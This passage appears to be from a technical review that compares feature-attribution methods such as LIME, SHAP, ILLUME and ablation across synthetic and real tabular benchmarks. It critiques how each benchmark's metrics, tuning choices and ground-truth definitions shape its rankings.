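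Katakam's network fitted its training data perfectly even though the labels contained random noise, so it may have used some of the irrelevant features. On the two non-linear tasks, SHAP assigned 41 to 50 percent of its total attribution to irrelevant features, and LIME assigned about 62 percent. Some of that attribution could correctly describe an overfitted network. Katakam's own method, which filters out directions in which the network's output rarely varies, assigned the smallest share to irrelevant features on every task. However, such a filter would score well on this kind of test even if it hid something the network does.

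The labels also do not determine Katakam's true attributions. Each label is the class with the highest of three scores, and the true attributions use only the slopes of that score. Adding 5x₁ to all three scores could make x₁ the most important feature without changing any label, so no network could learn the difference from the labels.

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of tree models on 24 datasets, each with 1,000 rows and two features, X₁ and X₂. In half of the datasets, the label was the logical XOR of the features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. In the other half, it was NOT X₁, so X₂ was irrelevant. The datasets also differed in the correlation between the features (0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1) and the proportion of labels flipped at random (0, 25 or 50 percent).

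For XOR without noise, the true importance was set to 0.5 for each feature. For NOT, it was set to 1 for X₁ and ρ for X₂, because a correlated feature was considered to have an indirect influence. However, the single decision trees relied entirely on X₁ on all four noise-free NOT datasets, even when the true importance of X₂ was set to 0.9 or 1. An explanation that correctly assigned X₂ zero importance would therefore have scored lower. The random forest trained on the same data did use X₂, which accounted for 39 percent of the forest's internal importance at a correlation of 0.9.

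At 50 percent noise, the labels are random and unrelated to the features. One tree trained on a NOT dataset with this much noise split only on X₂, which was irrelevant by design. A third of the 24 datasets have this noise level, so averages over all of them partly measure how explanations differ from a rule that the classifier could not have found.

With these limits, Ayad and colleagues reported several differences between methods:

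- Noise affected TreeInterpreter the most. This method divides a tree's prediction into contributions from the splits along its path.
- LIME and a plain local surrogate were the least affected by noise and correlation, but both gave too much importance to irrelevant features.
- The SHAP variants agreed closely with one another and were the least consistent with the stated truth. On the XOR datasets, correlation increased the importance they gave to X₂ and made it less stable.

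Ayad and colleagues list class imbalance among the properties they studied but report no separate result for it. Their design may also have confounded imbalance with correlation. If positive feature values count as true and the features have averages of 0 and 1, XOR is true for 50 percent of rows when the features are independent and 34 percent when they are perfectly correlated. Some of the apparent effect of correlation could therefore be an effect of imbalance.

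Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that comparing explanations with an ideal truth obscures differences between models that perform similarly. The tree and the forest in the NOT example were both perfectly accurate without noise, but only the forest used X₂, so someone choosing between them would want their explanations to differ.

### Testing for patterns instead of exact values

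*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the training problem by pairing each synthetic dataset with a neural network that is handcrafted rather than trained, with perfect accuracy and a specific behavior to detect. The network follows the intended rule by construction, but it may be much simpler than any classifier a bank would use.

*Compare-xAI*, by Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, also evaluates explanations without exact true values. It uses functional tests, which in software engineering check whether a program meets a user's requirement. In one test, a model treats cough and fever identically, and the explanation must give them equal importance. Other tests check whether a method ranks features correctly or resists deliberate manipulation. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1, and the benchmark covers more than 16 methods and 22 tests.

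For the loan classifier, such a test might require debts to rank above employment and the application channel to receive zero. Ablation, Shapley values and the weighted linear fit would all pass, whereas a test that required exact values would fail at least two of them. The ranking test is less precise, however, since (0.9, 0.1, 0) would also pass.

Belaid and colleagues exclude any test for which two opposite explanations could both be correct. They run each test once, with default settings and no fixed random seed, to imitate the way many data scientists use these tools. This is a reasonable way to measure ordinary use, but a method with random steps may pass or fail by luck. None of the methods they evaluated passed every test.

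### What carries over to real data

The most consistent finding across these tests is that LIME's attributions get worse as the number of features grows. It appears in both SENECA and the XAI-Bench replication, which use different classifiers and different definitions of the true explanation. The ranking of LIME and SHAP is much less consistent because it depends on whether the true explanation is defined as a feature's slope or its contribution.

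Synthetic data can be made more realistic, but the true explanations are then less certain. Liu and colleagues simulated a wine-quality dataset by copying the correlations between its 11 features and labeling the artificial wines with a model fitted to the real ones. For a decision tree trained on this data, the correlations with exact Shapley values were 0.945 for SHAPR, 0.825 for SHAP and 0.745 for LIME, the same order as before. But the simulated features were all normally distributed, so the result is weak evidence for how the methods perform on tables with many categorical columns.

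In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues made a synthetic copy of a flight-delay dataset. Their reference attribution multiplies each feature's value by a weight from the prediction model, then rescales the results to sum to the prediction. This is another explanation method, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with a known formula. Carmichael and Scheirer trained additive models on real datasets, which keeps the real correlations and categories while the true contributions remain known. Their approach seems a better compromise for most purposes, though it leaves out the complicated interactions that make black-box classifiers hard to explain.

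Most of these tests did not measure robustness, and a good average score does not guarantee it. If e(x) is the distance between an explanation and the true attribution t(x), then

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖t(x) − t(x′)‖ + e(x) + e(x′)

If an explanation's error is at most 0.01 at each of two inputs, the explanation can change between them by at most 0.02 more than the true attribution does. Applying this limit throughout the data requires small errors at every input, but the studies report only average errors. Errors as large as those in SENECA make the limit too loose to be useful. The true attribution can also jump between inputs, as contributions in tree models do.

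Ayad and colleagues measured robustness as the average distance between the explanations of similar inputs. The plain local surrogate was the most robust method on their synthetic data, with distances of 0.15 for XOR and 0.08 for NOT, but it often gave the irrelevant feature substantial importance. KernelSHAP's distances were 0.21 and 0.16. LIME was the least robust of the six methods on the synthetic data, at 0.33 and 0.27, but the most robust on the real German credit dataset, with a distance of 0.00 compared with 0.03 for KernelSHAP.

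## LIME, SHAP and surrogates compared on 18 datasets

Real datasets come without true attributions, so comparisons on them must use measures of robustness and faithfulness. Piaggesi and colleagues scored LIME, SHAP, two logistic regressions and their own method, ILLUME, on 18 datasets from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository. LIME was the most robust method but the least faithful, while SHAP had the highest average faithfulness and the lowest robustness. ILLUME came close to the best score on both measures.

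These results may be weaker evidence of a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness than they look, because the robustness ranking probably depends more on whether a method reports slopes or contributions than on how steady the method is.

The datasets have between 208 and 10,459 rows and between 7 and 71 columns, and eight of them include categorical columns. For each dataset, Piaggesi and colleagues trained three classifiers, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, on 80 percent of the rows and used the other 20 percent for evaluation. All three classifiers are boosted ensembles, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

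Faithfulness here is the rank correlation of distances described earlier, and robustness is the similarity of a row's explanation to those of its 20 nearest neighbors in the same predicted class. Higher is better for both. In a small dataset, some of those neighbors can be far from the row. The sonar dataset has only 42 test rows in two classes, so if the neighbors come from the test set, they include almost the whole class.

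The two logistic regressions are global surrogates. One uses the original columns, and the other uses a smaller set of new features, made by combining the columns with the same linear formula for every row.

### How ILLUME computes an attribution

A logistic regression normally has one set of coefficients for all applicants. ILLUME also fits a single logistic regression, but it first gives each applicant a separate linear formula for combining the columns:

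1. A neural network with three layers takes a row x and returns a grid of weights W(x). Each weight Wⱼᵣ links an original feature j to a new feature r.
2. ILLUME uses these weights to compute the new features, zᵣ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵣxⱼ.
3. It fits one logistic regression to the new features of all the training rows, so as to reproduce the classifier's decisions. This gives one coefficient βᵣ for each new feature.
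4. It carries the coefficients back to the original features. The attribution for feature j is ψⱼ = Σᵣ βᵣWⱼᵣ.

Suppose an applicant's debts are 2 standard deviations above average and their income is 1 below. For this applicant, the network returns the formulas z₁ = 0.5 × debts − 0.2 × income and z₂ = 0.1 × debts + 0.1 × income, so z₁ is 1.2 and z₂ is 0.1. If the regression coefficients are 2 for z₁ and −1 for z₂, the log-odds of default are 2 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 2.3, leaving out the intercept. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 for debts and 2 × (−0.2) − 0.1 = −0.5 for income.

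ILLUME reports 0.9 for debts and −0.5 for income, which do not add up to the output of 2.3. To get each feature's share of the output, a user would have to multiply these numbers by the features' values, which gives 1.8 for debts and 0.5 for income.

#### Decision conditioning and stability

During training, the network learns to keep rows with similar features close together in the space of new features. *Decision conditioning* adds a second goal, which is to keep rows with similar predictions close together as well. For each row i, the training procedure turns distances into probabilities:

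Sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²) / Σᵥ exp(−dᵢᵥ²)

The probability Sᵢⱼ is large if row j is one of the closest rows to row i. The procedure computes these probabilities once from the predictions and once from the new features, then penalizes the difference between them. Another penalty of the same kind encourages rows with similar new features to have similar weights. The classifier's predictions affect the network only through these penalties, not as inputs.

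The *stability* term concerns small changes to the input. When a feature changes slightly, the new features change for two reasons: the value in the formula is different, and the network may return a different formula. In symbols,

∂zᵣ/∂xⱼ = Wⱼᵣ + Σᵥ xᵥ · ∂Wᵥᵣ/∂xⱼ

The stability term penalizes the second part, so that similar applicants get similar formulas. It also brings ILLUME's attributions closer to the slopes of the surrogate's log-odds. If the second part is zero, the attribution for feature j, Σᵣ βᵣWⱼᵣ, is exactly the slope for that feature.

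When the surrogate's decision differs from the classifier's, ILLUME looks for the closest row with the same predicted class and a correct surrogate decision. It then shifts the applicant's formula toward that row's formula until the surrogate's decision matches the classifier's.

On synthetic data, ILLUME's network took 8 to 15 seconds to train, after which each explanation took about 5 milliseconds. LIME took 3 to 28 seconds per explanation.

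### Average scores

The averages below come from the postprint by Piaggesi and colleagues, who measured the effect of each training term only on the property it was meant to improve.

| Method | Robustness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.978 | 0.230 |
| ILLUME | 0.959 | 0.656 |
| ILLUME without the stability term | 0.863 | – |
| ILLUME without decision conditioning | – | 0.397 |
| Logistic regression, new features | 0.494 | 0.496 |
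| Logistic regression, original columns | 0.414 | 0.485 |
| SHAP (TreeSHAP) | 0.373 | 0.663 |

Removing the stability term lowered ILLUME's robustness by 10 percent. Removing decision conditioning lowered its faithfulness by 39 percent, which left it less faithful than either logistic regression.

Piaggesi and colleagues ranked the six methods in each comparison and averaged the ranks. They used a Friedman test to check whether any of the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain, and the result was significant at the 0.001 level. They then compared pairs of methods with a Nemenyi test at 90 percent confidence. ILLUME had the best average rank on faithfulness. LIME had the best average rank on robustness, but its lead over ILLUME was not significant.

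The Nemenyi test detects only large differences, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. With six methods and 18 datasets, two average ranks must differ by about 1.6 to be significantly different. An earlier version of the paper reports average faithfulness ranks of 1.67 for ILLUME, 2.06 for SHAP and 3.61 for logistic regression on the original columns. SHAP's lead of 1.55 over logistic regression therefore falls just short of significance.

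### Differences between datasets

The appendix lists separate scores for LightGBM and XGBoost. These are the XGBoost scores for three of the datasets, with robustness before the slash and faithfulness after it:

| Method | German credit | Ionosphere | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.782 / 0.005 | 0.950 / 0.162 | 0.856 / 0.042 |
| ILLUME | 0.996 / 0.492 | 0.772 / 0.244 | 0.952 / 0.223 |
| Logistic regression, original columns | 0.320 / 0.200 | 0.351 / 0.551 | 0.174 / 0.209 |
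| SHAP | 0.071 / 0.358 | 0.322 / 0.914 | 0.278 / 0.107 |

On the German credit data, ILLUME beat every other method in the table on both measures. On ionosphere, a set of radar readings, SHAP and the plain logistic regression were both far more faithful than ILLUME. No method was very faithful on wine, where SHAP scored half as high as the logistic regression.

The appendix also shows why SHAP has the higher average faithfulness but ILLUME has the better average rank. ILLUME scored higher than SHAP on 11 of the 18 datasets with each classifier, but SHAP often won by larger margins. On sonar with XGBoost, for example, SHAP scored 0.633 and ILLUME 0.183.

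Most of ILLUME's wins came from tables with categorical columns. It beat SHAP in 14 of 16 comparisons on those datasets, but in only 8 of 20 on purely numerical ones. A lender's table usually has categorical columns, so the average over all 18 datasets may understate how well ILLUME does on this measure for credit data. Dataset size could explain part of the pattern. Sonar leaves only 166 rows for training a neural network, and ionosphere leaves 280. But SHAP also won on the numerical FICO dataset, the largest of the 18.

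### How the best scores were chosen

The main table reports averages of the *best* scores, and the best setting for robustness was not necessarily the best one for faithfulness. For example, ILLUME's robustness score comes from a version with an extra penalty that keeps the new features uncorrelated, while its faithfulness score comes from a version without that penalty.

The accuracy of the surrogates confirms that the robustness and faithfulness scores often describe different models. In 31 of the 36 combinations of dataset and classifier in the appendix, the ILLUME surrogate used for robustness agrees with the classifier on a different percentage of rows than the one used for faithfulness. On wine with LightGBM, the robustness surrogate agrees on 64.2 percent of rows and the faithfulness surrogate on 72.3 percent. A user has to choose one version of ILLUME, and the main table does not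 show that any single version reaches both 0.959 and 0.656.

LIME's two scores may also come from different settings, because Piaggesi and colleagues tried four sizes for its set of artificial rows, from 100 to 5,000. They list no settings to tune for TreeSHAP, and the logistic regression on the original columns has the same accuracy in both sets of results. Choosing the best settings separately for each score therefore helps ILLUME and LIME more than the competing methods.

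The averages also seem to use whichever *classifier* gave the best score on each dataset. Averaging the higher of SHAP's two robustness scores for each dataset in the appendix gives 0.370, the figure in the earlier version of the paper. The same calculation for LIME gives the earlier figure of 0.917. SHAP's average was 0.300 with LightGBM and 0.346 with XGBoost.

On some datasets, robustness depends heavily on which model is being explained. On yeast, a dataset of proteins, SHAP's robustness was 0.128 with LightGBM and 0.813 with XGBoost, while LIME's was 0.289 with LightGBM and 0.941 with XGBoost. A high score with XGBoost therefore doesn't show that the same method will be robust with LightGBM.

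The order of the top two methods on robustness is especially uncertain. In the earlier version, ILLUME led LIME by 0.953 to 0.917. In the later version, which includes CatBoost, LIME's score rose to 0.978, while SHAP's hardly changed, from 0.370 to 0.373. More tuning of LIME is a likely reason. LIME's robustness also varied across settings and classifiers, with a median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) of 0.103, about five times its lead over ILLUME in the later version. ILLUME's robustness varied less, with a deviation of 0.062, but its faithfulness had a deviation of 0.097, compared with 0.026 for SHAP.

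### Slopes and contributions in the robustness ranking

This selection does not explain why LIME and ILLUME score above 0.95 on robustness while some other methods score below 0.5. Judging by the paper's formulas, the cause may be that the methods report different quantities. ILLUME reports a slope, Σᵣ βᵣWⱼᵣ. For the two logistic regressions, Piaggesi and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value, which gives a contribution. SHAP values are also contributions.

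The logistic regression on the original columns has the same coefficients for every row, so if Piaggesi and colleagues had reported them directly, its robustness would have been 1 and it would have ranked first. They instead reported contributions, which are the coefficients multiplied by the feature values, and this change alone reduced the score to 0.414. Contributions can change direction even between close neighbors, as in the earlier linear example, where the cosine similarity was −0.6.

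The other logistic regression supports the same conclusion. It uses one linear formula for all rows, so its slopes are necessarily steadier than those of ILLUME, whose formula varies from row to row. Yet it scored 0.494, while ILLUME scored 0.959. ILLUME still scored 0.863 without the stability term, so stability training cannot explain most of the gap.

Piaggesi and colleagues also tested versions of both methods that explain predictions with decision rules, such as "income below $30,000", instead of feature importance. Rules involve no choice between slopes and contributions. With rules, the single formula was *more* robust than ILLUME (0.672 against 0.505), as one would expect from the designs of the two methods.

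This reading is an inference from the formulas. Multiplying ILLUME's attributions by the feature values and recomputing the robustness score could test it. Piaggesi and colleagues instead attribute the weaker robustness of some methods to a lack of stability training.

#### Whether LIME reported slopes

The argument also depends on whether Piaggesi and colleagues kept LIME's default binning, which would make the coefficients closer to contributions. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that LIME without binning resembles slope-based methods.

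One of the paper's additional experiments suggests that LIME was run without binning. The experiment used a synthetic dataset of four features with a known order of importance, and scored every explanation by its cosine similarity to the same list, (4, 2, 1, 0). LIME scored at least 0.992 with all three classifiers, so its coefficients for the most important feature must have been positive for almost every input. This would be practically impossible with binning and a wide kernel, because each coefficient would be the average output inside the input's bin minus the average outside it. Across four equally common bins, these differences add up to zero, so a feature with any effect would have a negative coefficient in at least one bin.

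KDD Lab hosts the code for LORE, another method in the paper, and its *Source code for xailib.explainers.lime_explainer* turns binning off by default. This is only circumstantial evidence that Piaggesi and colleagues used the same setting on the 18 datasets.

#### Why LIME scores so high

If binning was off and the other settings were at their defaults, LIME would fit almost the same line for every applicant, so its explanations would hardly differ. The artificial rows are centered on the average of the training data, and the closeness weights move that center 1/(1 + ν²) of the way toward the applicant, where ν is the kernel width. With 20 standardized numerical columns, ν² is 11.25, so the center moves only 8 percent of the way.

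Explanations that barely change score well on robustness and poorly on this measure of faithfulness, which is LIME's pattern. A second measure of robustness in the appendix supports this explanation. It asks whether similar rows get similar explanations *and* dissimilar rows get dissimilar ones, by computing the rank correlation between the distances among rows and the distances among their explanations, within each predicted class. These are the averages over the 18 datasets with LightGBM:

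| Method | Robustness to nearby rows | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| ILLUME | 0.930 | 0.728 |
| LIME | 0.863 | 0.248 |
| Logistic regression, original columns | 0.370 | 0.537 |
| SHAP | 0.300 | 0.365 |

LIME falls from second place to last. If its explanations differ mainly because of random sampling, the differences will depend little on how far apart the applicants are. The logistic regression moves from third to second, because multiplying its fixed coefficients by the feature values makes its explanations vary with the input. ILLUME leads on both measures, so its robustness does not come from giving everyone the same explanation.

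### Training that matches the tests

Whether a method reports slopes or contributions explains less of the faithfulness ranking. Contributions depend on the feature values, so they tend to change when the prediction does. The three methods that report contributions all scored above LIME, but ILLUME reports slopes and scored almost as high as SHAP.

Decision conditioning probably accounts for this. It trains the network to put rows with similar predictions close together and to give nearby rows similar weights. ILLUME computes its attributions from those weights, so rows with similar predictions should have similar attributions, which is almost exactly what the faithfulness score measures. Similarly, the stability term discourages changes between neighboring rows, which lower the robustness score. LIME and SHAP have no training step that targets either measure.

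Training a method for a desirable property is reasonable, but a high score on a test of that property does not show that the attributions identify the right features. In the SENECA test with four features, removing decision conditioning did not reduce ILLUME's accuracy; its similarity to the known true attributions was 0.603 without conditioning and 0.588 with it. The same change lowered ILLUME's faithfulness score on real data by 39 percent.

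Piaggesi and colleagues designed ILLUME, chose the measures and tuned the competing methods, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The research program behind ILLUME would also benefit from its success. A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, calls ILLUME a "breakthrough" and proposes further work to consolidate it.

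## Benchmarks built on shared toolkits

When research groups write their own code, their comparisons of explanation methods can disagree because the groups cleaned the data or calculated a score differently. Shared toolkits remove some of these differences. They also let people with no method of their own to promote run comparisons. The 18-dataset study was run by people who had a method to promote.

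Five benchmarks published from 2021 to 2026 give conflicting results on whether LIME or SHAP is more faithful and which is more robust. Much of the conflict seems to come from settings that toolkits leave to the user, and from scores that suit one kind of explanation, slopes or contributions, better than the other.

### What a toolkit fixes and what it leaves open

Toolkits differ in how much they supply. According to *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), Captum, an explanation library for the neural-network framework PyTorch, offers 22 explanation methods but only two metrics, while Quantus offers 37 metrics but users must supply their own data and trained models. The paper's own toolkit, also called BEExAI, covers the whole process from preparing a table to ranking the methods.

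Even a complete toolkit requires choices that have no standard answer. Sithakoul and colleagues explain the classifier's predicted class because the true class is unknown in real use. They replace removed features with zero, a choice they justify for neural networks. They also call for more research on how the baseline affects the scores.

For regression tasks, they also rank features by the absolute values of their attributions. On a dataset of diamond prices, this changed the shape of the sufficiency curve. With the signs kept, the score changed sharply at first, hardly changed for a while, and then changed sharply again when the ranking reached features with large negative attributions. Two users of the same metric code could therefore get different results from identical attributions if only one of them drops the signs.

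The settings of the explanation methods matter at least as much. A toolkit can run LIME or KernelSHAP with one command, but someone still has to choose the number of samples, the kernel width and the baseline.

### LEAF: the same input explained 50 times

In *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) introduced LEAF, a toolkit for evaluating local linear explanations. They compared LIME and KernelSHAP on four datasets with 10, 15, 30 and 279 features, using six types of classifier, and explained each of 100 rows 50 times.

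LEAF's *reiteration similarity* measures repeatability. It takes the most important features from two runs on the same input and divides the number they share by the number of distinct features across both selections. If each run selects four features and three of them match, the similarity is 3/5. LEAF does not measure robustness to changes in the input.

KernelSHAP was perfectly repeatable on the dataset with 10 features, because its default number of evaluations is enough to try every coalition of up to 11 features. On the three datasets with more features, it had to sample, and its explanations varied between runs. Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is not generally more repeatable than LIME.

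They measured faithfulness in two ways. *Local fidelity* is the agreement between the surrogate and the classifier on artificial rows near the input. *Local concordance* is 1 − |f(x) − g(x)| at the input itself, where f is the classifier and g is the surrogate using only the features shown to the user. For one person in a dataset on drug use, with four features shown, LIME had higher local fidelity than SHAP (0.762 against 0.375) but lower local concordance (0.78 against 0.949).

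Each method scored best on the measure closest to its own objective. Amparore and colleagues warn that local fidelity could be biased toward LIME for this reason. SHAP's concordance falls below 1 only when some features are left out of the displayed explanation. In this case, the four largest SHAP values gave 0.67, while the model's prediction was 0.72.

Another LEAF measure, *prescriptivity*, is closer to what a declined applicant might want. It uses the explanation to find the smallest change that should bring the applicant to the decision boundary, then measures how close the classifier's output is to that boundary after the change. Both methods did well for linear and logistic models but poorly for neural networks, nearest-neighbor classifiers and support vector machines.

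### Two credit and income datasets

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME and SHAP on the Adult income and German credit datasets. The classifiers were logistic regression and two boosted tree ensembles, XGBoost and CatBoost.

Bodria and colleagues found much higher surrogate fidelity for LIME (0.96 to 0.999) than for SHAP (0.61 to 0.91). SHAP has no surrogate to score, so they trained a classifier on the sum of each row's SHAP values. Exact SHAP values sum to the model's output minus a constant, so a single cutoff on that sum should reproduce every decision. The low scores therefore probably reflect the added classifier more than SHAP itself.

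Their other two measures are more informative. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions and the effects of removing features, averaged over 50 rows. Instability is the local Lipschitz estimate averaged over 30 rows, and lower values are better.

| Dataset and classifier | Faithfulness: LIME | Faithfulness: SHAP | Instability: LIME | Instability: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, XGBoost | 0.03 | 0.36 | 10.16 | 2.17 |
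| Adult, CatBoost | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| German credit, XGBoost | 0.16 | 0.44 | 26.08 | 38.43 |
| German credit, CatBoost | 0.34 | 0.43 | 2.49 | 15.92 |

SHAP was more faithful in all four cases, although the gap in the last row is small given samples of 50 and score standard deviations above 0.3. For logistic regression on German credit, LIME was slightly ahead, at 0.23 against 0.19. SHAP was more robust on adult, and LIME was more robust on German credit. Two datasets are too few to tell which of their characteristics caused the reversal.

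### OpenXAI: slopes as the standard

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) supplies seven real datasets, one synthetic dataset, trained models and public leaderboards. The models are logistic regressions and neural networks, with no tree ensembles. A revised version of the benchmark compares LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods, along with a baseline that returns random numbers.

LIME was among the most faithful methods in this benchmark, and SHAP was far behind. For logistic regression, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues treat the model's coefficients as the true explanation. They also report PGI, the average change in output when noise disturbs the features ranked as important. These are the results on HELOC, a dataset of home equity loans:

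| Method | What it reports | Rank correlation with coefficients | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slope | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | Slope | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| Gradient × input | Contribution | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | Contribution | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Random numbers | Neither | 0.002 | 0.039 |

*Gradient × input* multiplies the plain gradient by each feature's value. This lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.291, the same score as SHAP's. As in the SENECA tests, SHAP's low score does not show that it misrepresents the model, because the score compares SHAP's contributions with slopes.

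PGI also favors slopes, although it looks more neutral because it uses the model's outputs. It adds noise of the same size to every continuous feature, so the output changes most for the features with the steepest slopes. An applicant with average debts gets a debt contribution near zero, but noise in the debts can change the prediction a lot.

#### Stability at a hundred-thousandth

OpenXAI measures robustness by relative input stability and relative output stability, both reported as logarithms, and lower values are better. Integrated Gradients did best, with averages of 1.95 and 1.86 across the datasets for logistic regression models. The plain gradient and gradient × input scored between about 3 and 4.5. LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and the baseline of random importance scores fell between roughly 10 and 15.

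These scores probably measure repeatability more than robustness. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to features scaled from 0 to 1. For incomes between $0 and $200,000, that is about $2. If an explanation changes completely from one run to the next, dividing its change by such a small shift gives a ratio of about 100,000, whose natural logarithm is 11.5. The random numbers scored between 11.6 and 12.8 on relative input stability for the logistic regressions on the synthetic, German credit and two medical datasets.

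The clearest evidence comes from SmoothGrad, whose input stability score on German credit was 8.87, against −0.01 for the plain gradient. This means SmoothGrad was about 7,000 times less stable. SmoothGrad only averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and a logistic regression's gradient hardly varies over such a small distance. Using the same noise for both inputs could not produce a difference this large, so SmoothGrad must have drawn fresh noise for each explanation. The same is likely true of LIME and SHAP, which also have random steps. All three methods without random steps had far better scores.

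### BEExAI: 53 datasets and a count of first places

Sithakoul and colleagues evaluated explanation methods on 53 datasets, using XGBoost and neural networks. They explained 1,000 test rows per dataset, repeated everything with five random seeds, and counted how often each method ranked first.

The benchmark's "SHAP" is *Shapley value sampling*, which adds features in random orders and averages the change in the model's output when a given feature is added. KernelSHAP is listed separately. On four of the six faithfulness metrics, Shapley value sampling ranked first for neural networks on at least 59 percent of the datasets, and no other method ranked first on more than 12 percent. The results for XGBoost were similar. An exception was infidelity, where the plain gradient ranked first for neural networks on 45 percent of the datasets, which is unsurprising because that metric rewards attributions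 that act as slopes.

The diamond dataset, which has nine features, shows how much the estimation method can matter. The table gives faithfulness correlations, where higher values are better.

| Model | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.728 | 0.773 | 0.884 |
| XGBoost | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.911 |

KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity if they use the same baseline. Yet for both models, they differ more from each other than KernelSHAP does from LIME. Approximation error is the most likely reason, so a low benchmark score for "SHAP" may reflect the particular sampling method used.

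On robustness, the plain gradient ranked first on 52 percent of datasets for neural networks, and Shapley value sampling ranked first on 62 percent for XGBoost. These results are weak evidence of robustness to small changes in the input, because Sithakoul and colleagues set the radius for max-sensitivity to the average distance between rows in the dataset. A "neighbor" could therefore differ from an applicant as much as another applicant typically does.

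Counting first places also hides how small the margins are. For XGBoost on the diamond data, one method gets first place even though the three methods' sensitivities, multiplied by 100, were 0.067, 0.068 and 0.068, with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.003 across seeds.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Classifiers | Most faithful | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amparore and colleagues | 4 | Six types | LIME or SHAP, depending on the measure | Not measured |
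| Bodria and colleagues | 2 | Logistic regression, XGBoost, CatBoost | SHAP for boosted trees | SHAP on adult, LIME on German credit |
| Agarwal, Ley and colleagues | 8 | Logistic regression, neural network | Gradient methods and LIME | Integrated Gradients |
| Sithakoul and colleagues | 53 | XGBoost, neural network | Shapley value sampling | Plain gradient (networks), Shapley value sampling (XGBoost) |

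### LIME, KernelSHAP and ablation on 32 datasets

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) generated explanations with Captum on 32 classification datasets from TabArena, a curated collection of tables, and scored the explanations with Quantus. They describe this as the first complete benchmark of faithfulness, robustness and complexity on a large number of tabular datasets, although BEExAI had already covered the same three properties on 53 datasets.

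The datasets have between 748 and 76,000 rows and between 4 and 1,776 features. Only one has more than 150 features, and the published averages imply a mean of about 36 for the others. Those averages are more consistent with a total of 31 datasets than 32.

The procedure for each dataset was as follows:

1. Train a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model, tuning each over 30 trials.
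2. Find the test rows that all three models classify correctly and those that all three get wrong.
3. Draw five rows per class from each group, where possible. A dataset with two classes thus contributes at most 20 rows.
4. Explain these rows with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation.
5. Score every explanation, then group the results by the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases) in bands of five percentage points from 50 to 100.

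Pereira and colleagues reversed the sign of the faithfulness estimate in their tables so that lower values would be better for every measure. The table below uses the usual sign. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest band average, for rows that all three models classified correctly.

| Measure | Good | LIME | KernelSHAP | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | High | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
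| Selectivity | Low | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Max-sensitivity | Low | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |
| Complexity | Low | 2.43 to 4.43 | 2.57 to 4.69 | 1.48 to 3.10 |

Ablation scored far better than the other methods on the faithfulness estimate, which itself works by ablating features. Pereira and colleagues call LIME the most robust method and KernelSHAP the least, but LIME is clearly more robust than ablation only in the worst case. On average sensitivity, ablation scored better than LIME in five of the ten bands.

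Complexity is the entropy of the attributions, which is low when a few features have most of the importance. In the band from 65 to 70, the average complexity is what would result from spreading importance equally over about 18 features for LIME, 25 for KernelSHAP and 6 for ablation. Random error could account for part of this difference, because it gives small non-zero scores to features the model hardly uses.

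#### A faithfulness measure that hardly separates the methods

The Quantus version of selectivity requires image input, so Pereira and colleagues reshaped each row to make its features look like pixels. The three methods' averages never differed by more than 0.041 within a band. Ablation had the best average in nine of the ten bands, but usually by less than 0.01.

This could mean that the three methods rank features about equally well, or that the order of removal has little effect on the score. The latter happened in the loan example, where random orders scored nearly as well as good ones on a closely related measure. Including random attributions, as OpenXAI and BEExAI do, would have distinguished these possibilities, but this benchmark does not include them.

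#### Worst-case peaks

Ablation's average sensitivity was often low, but its max-sensitivity reached 28.3 on correctly classified rows and 72.6 on misclassified ones. KernelSHAP's highest values were 10.6 and 8.3, and LIME's were 1.0 and 2.1.

The predictions of tree ensembles jump at splits, which would explain why ablation is steady on average but occasionally has large peaks in sensitivity. Pereira and colleagues made 20 copies of each row, with changes between 0.01 and 0.05 on normalized features. Most changes this small cross no split, and in six bands at least one average sensitivity for ablation was 0.000.

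The size of the peaks needs a different explanation. If the models output probabilities, every ablation score lies between −1 and 1 and can change by at most 2. A distance of 72.6 would then require at least 1,318 features, even if every one changed by the maximum amount. The software must therefore have rescaled the attributions or the distances, so 72.6 should not be read as a change in predicted risk. A peak may partly reflect division by a very small number.

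### Why LIME's faithfulness was near zero

LIME had poor faithfulness here but good results in OpenXAI, probably in large part because of the difference between slopes and contributions. Pereira and colleagues fitted LIME to rows with Gaussian noise, which gives slopes. The faithfulness estimate compares these slopes with contributions, measured as the drops in output when features return to a baseline.

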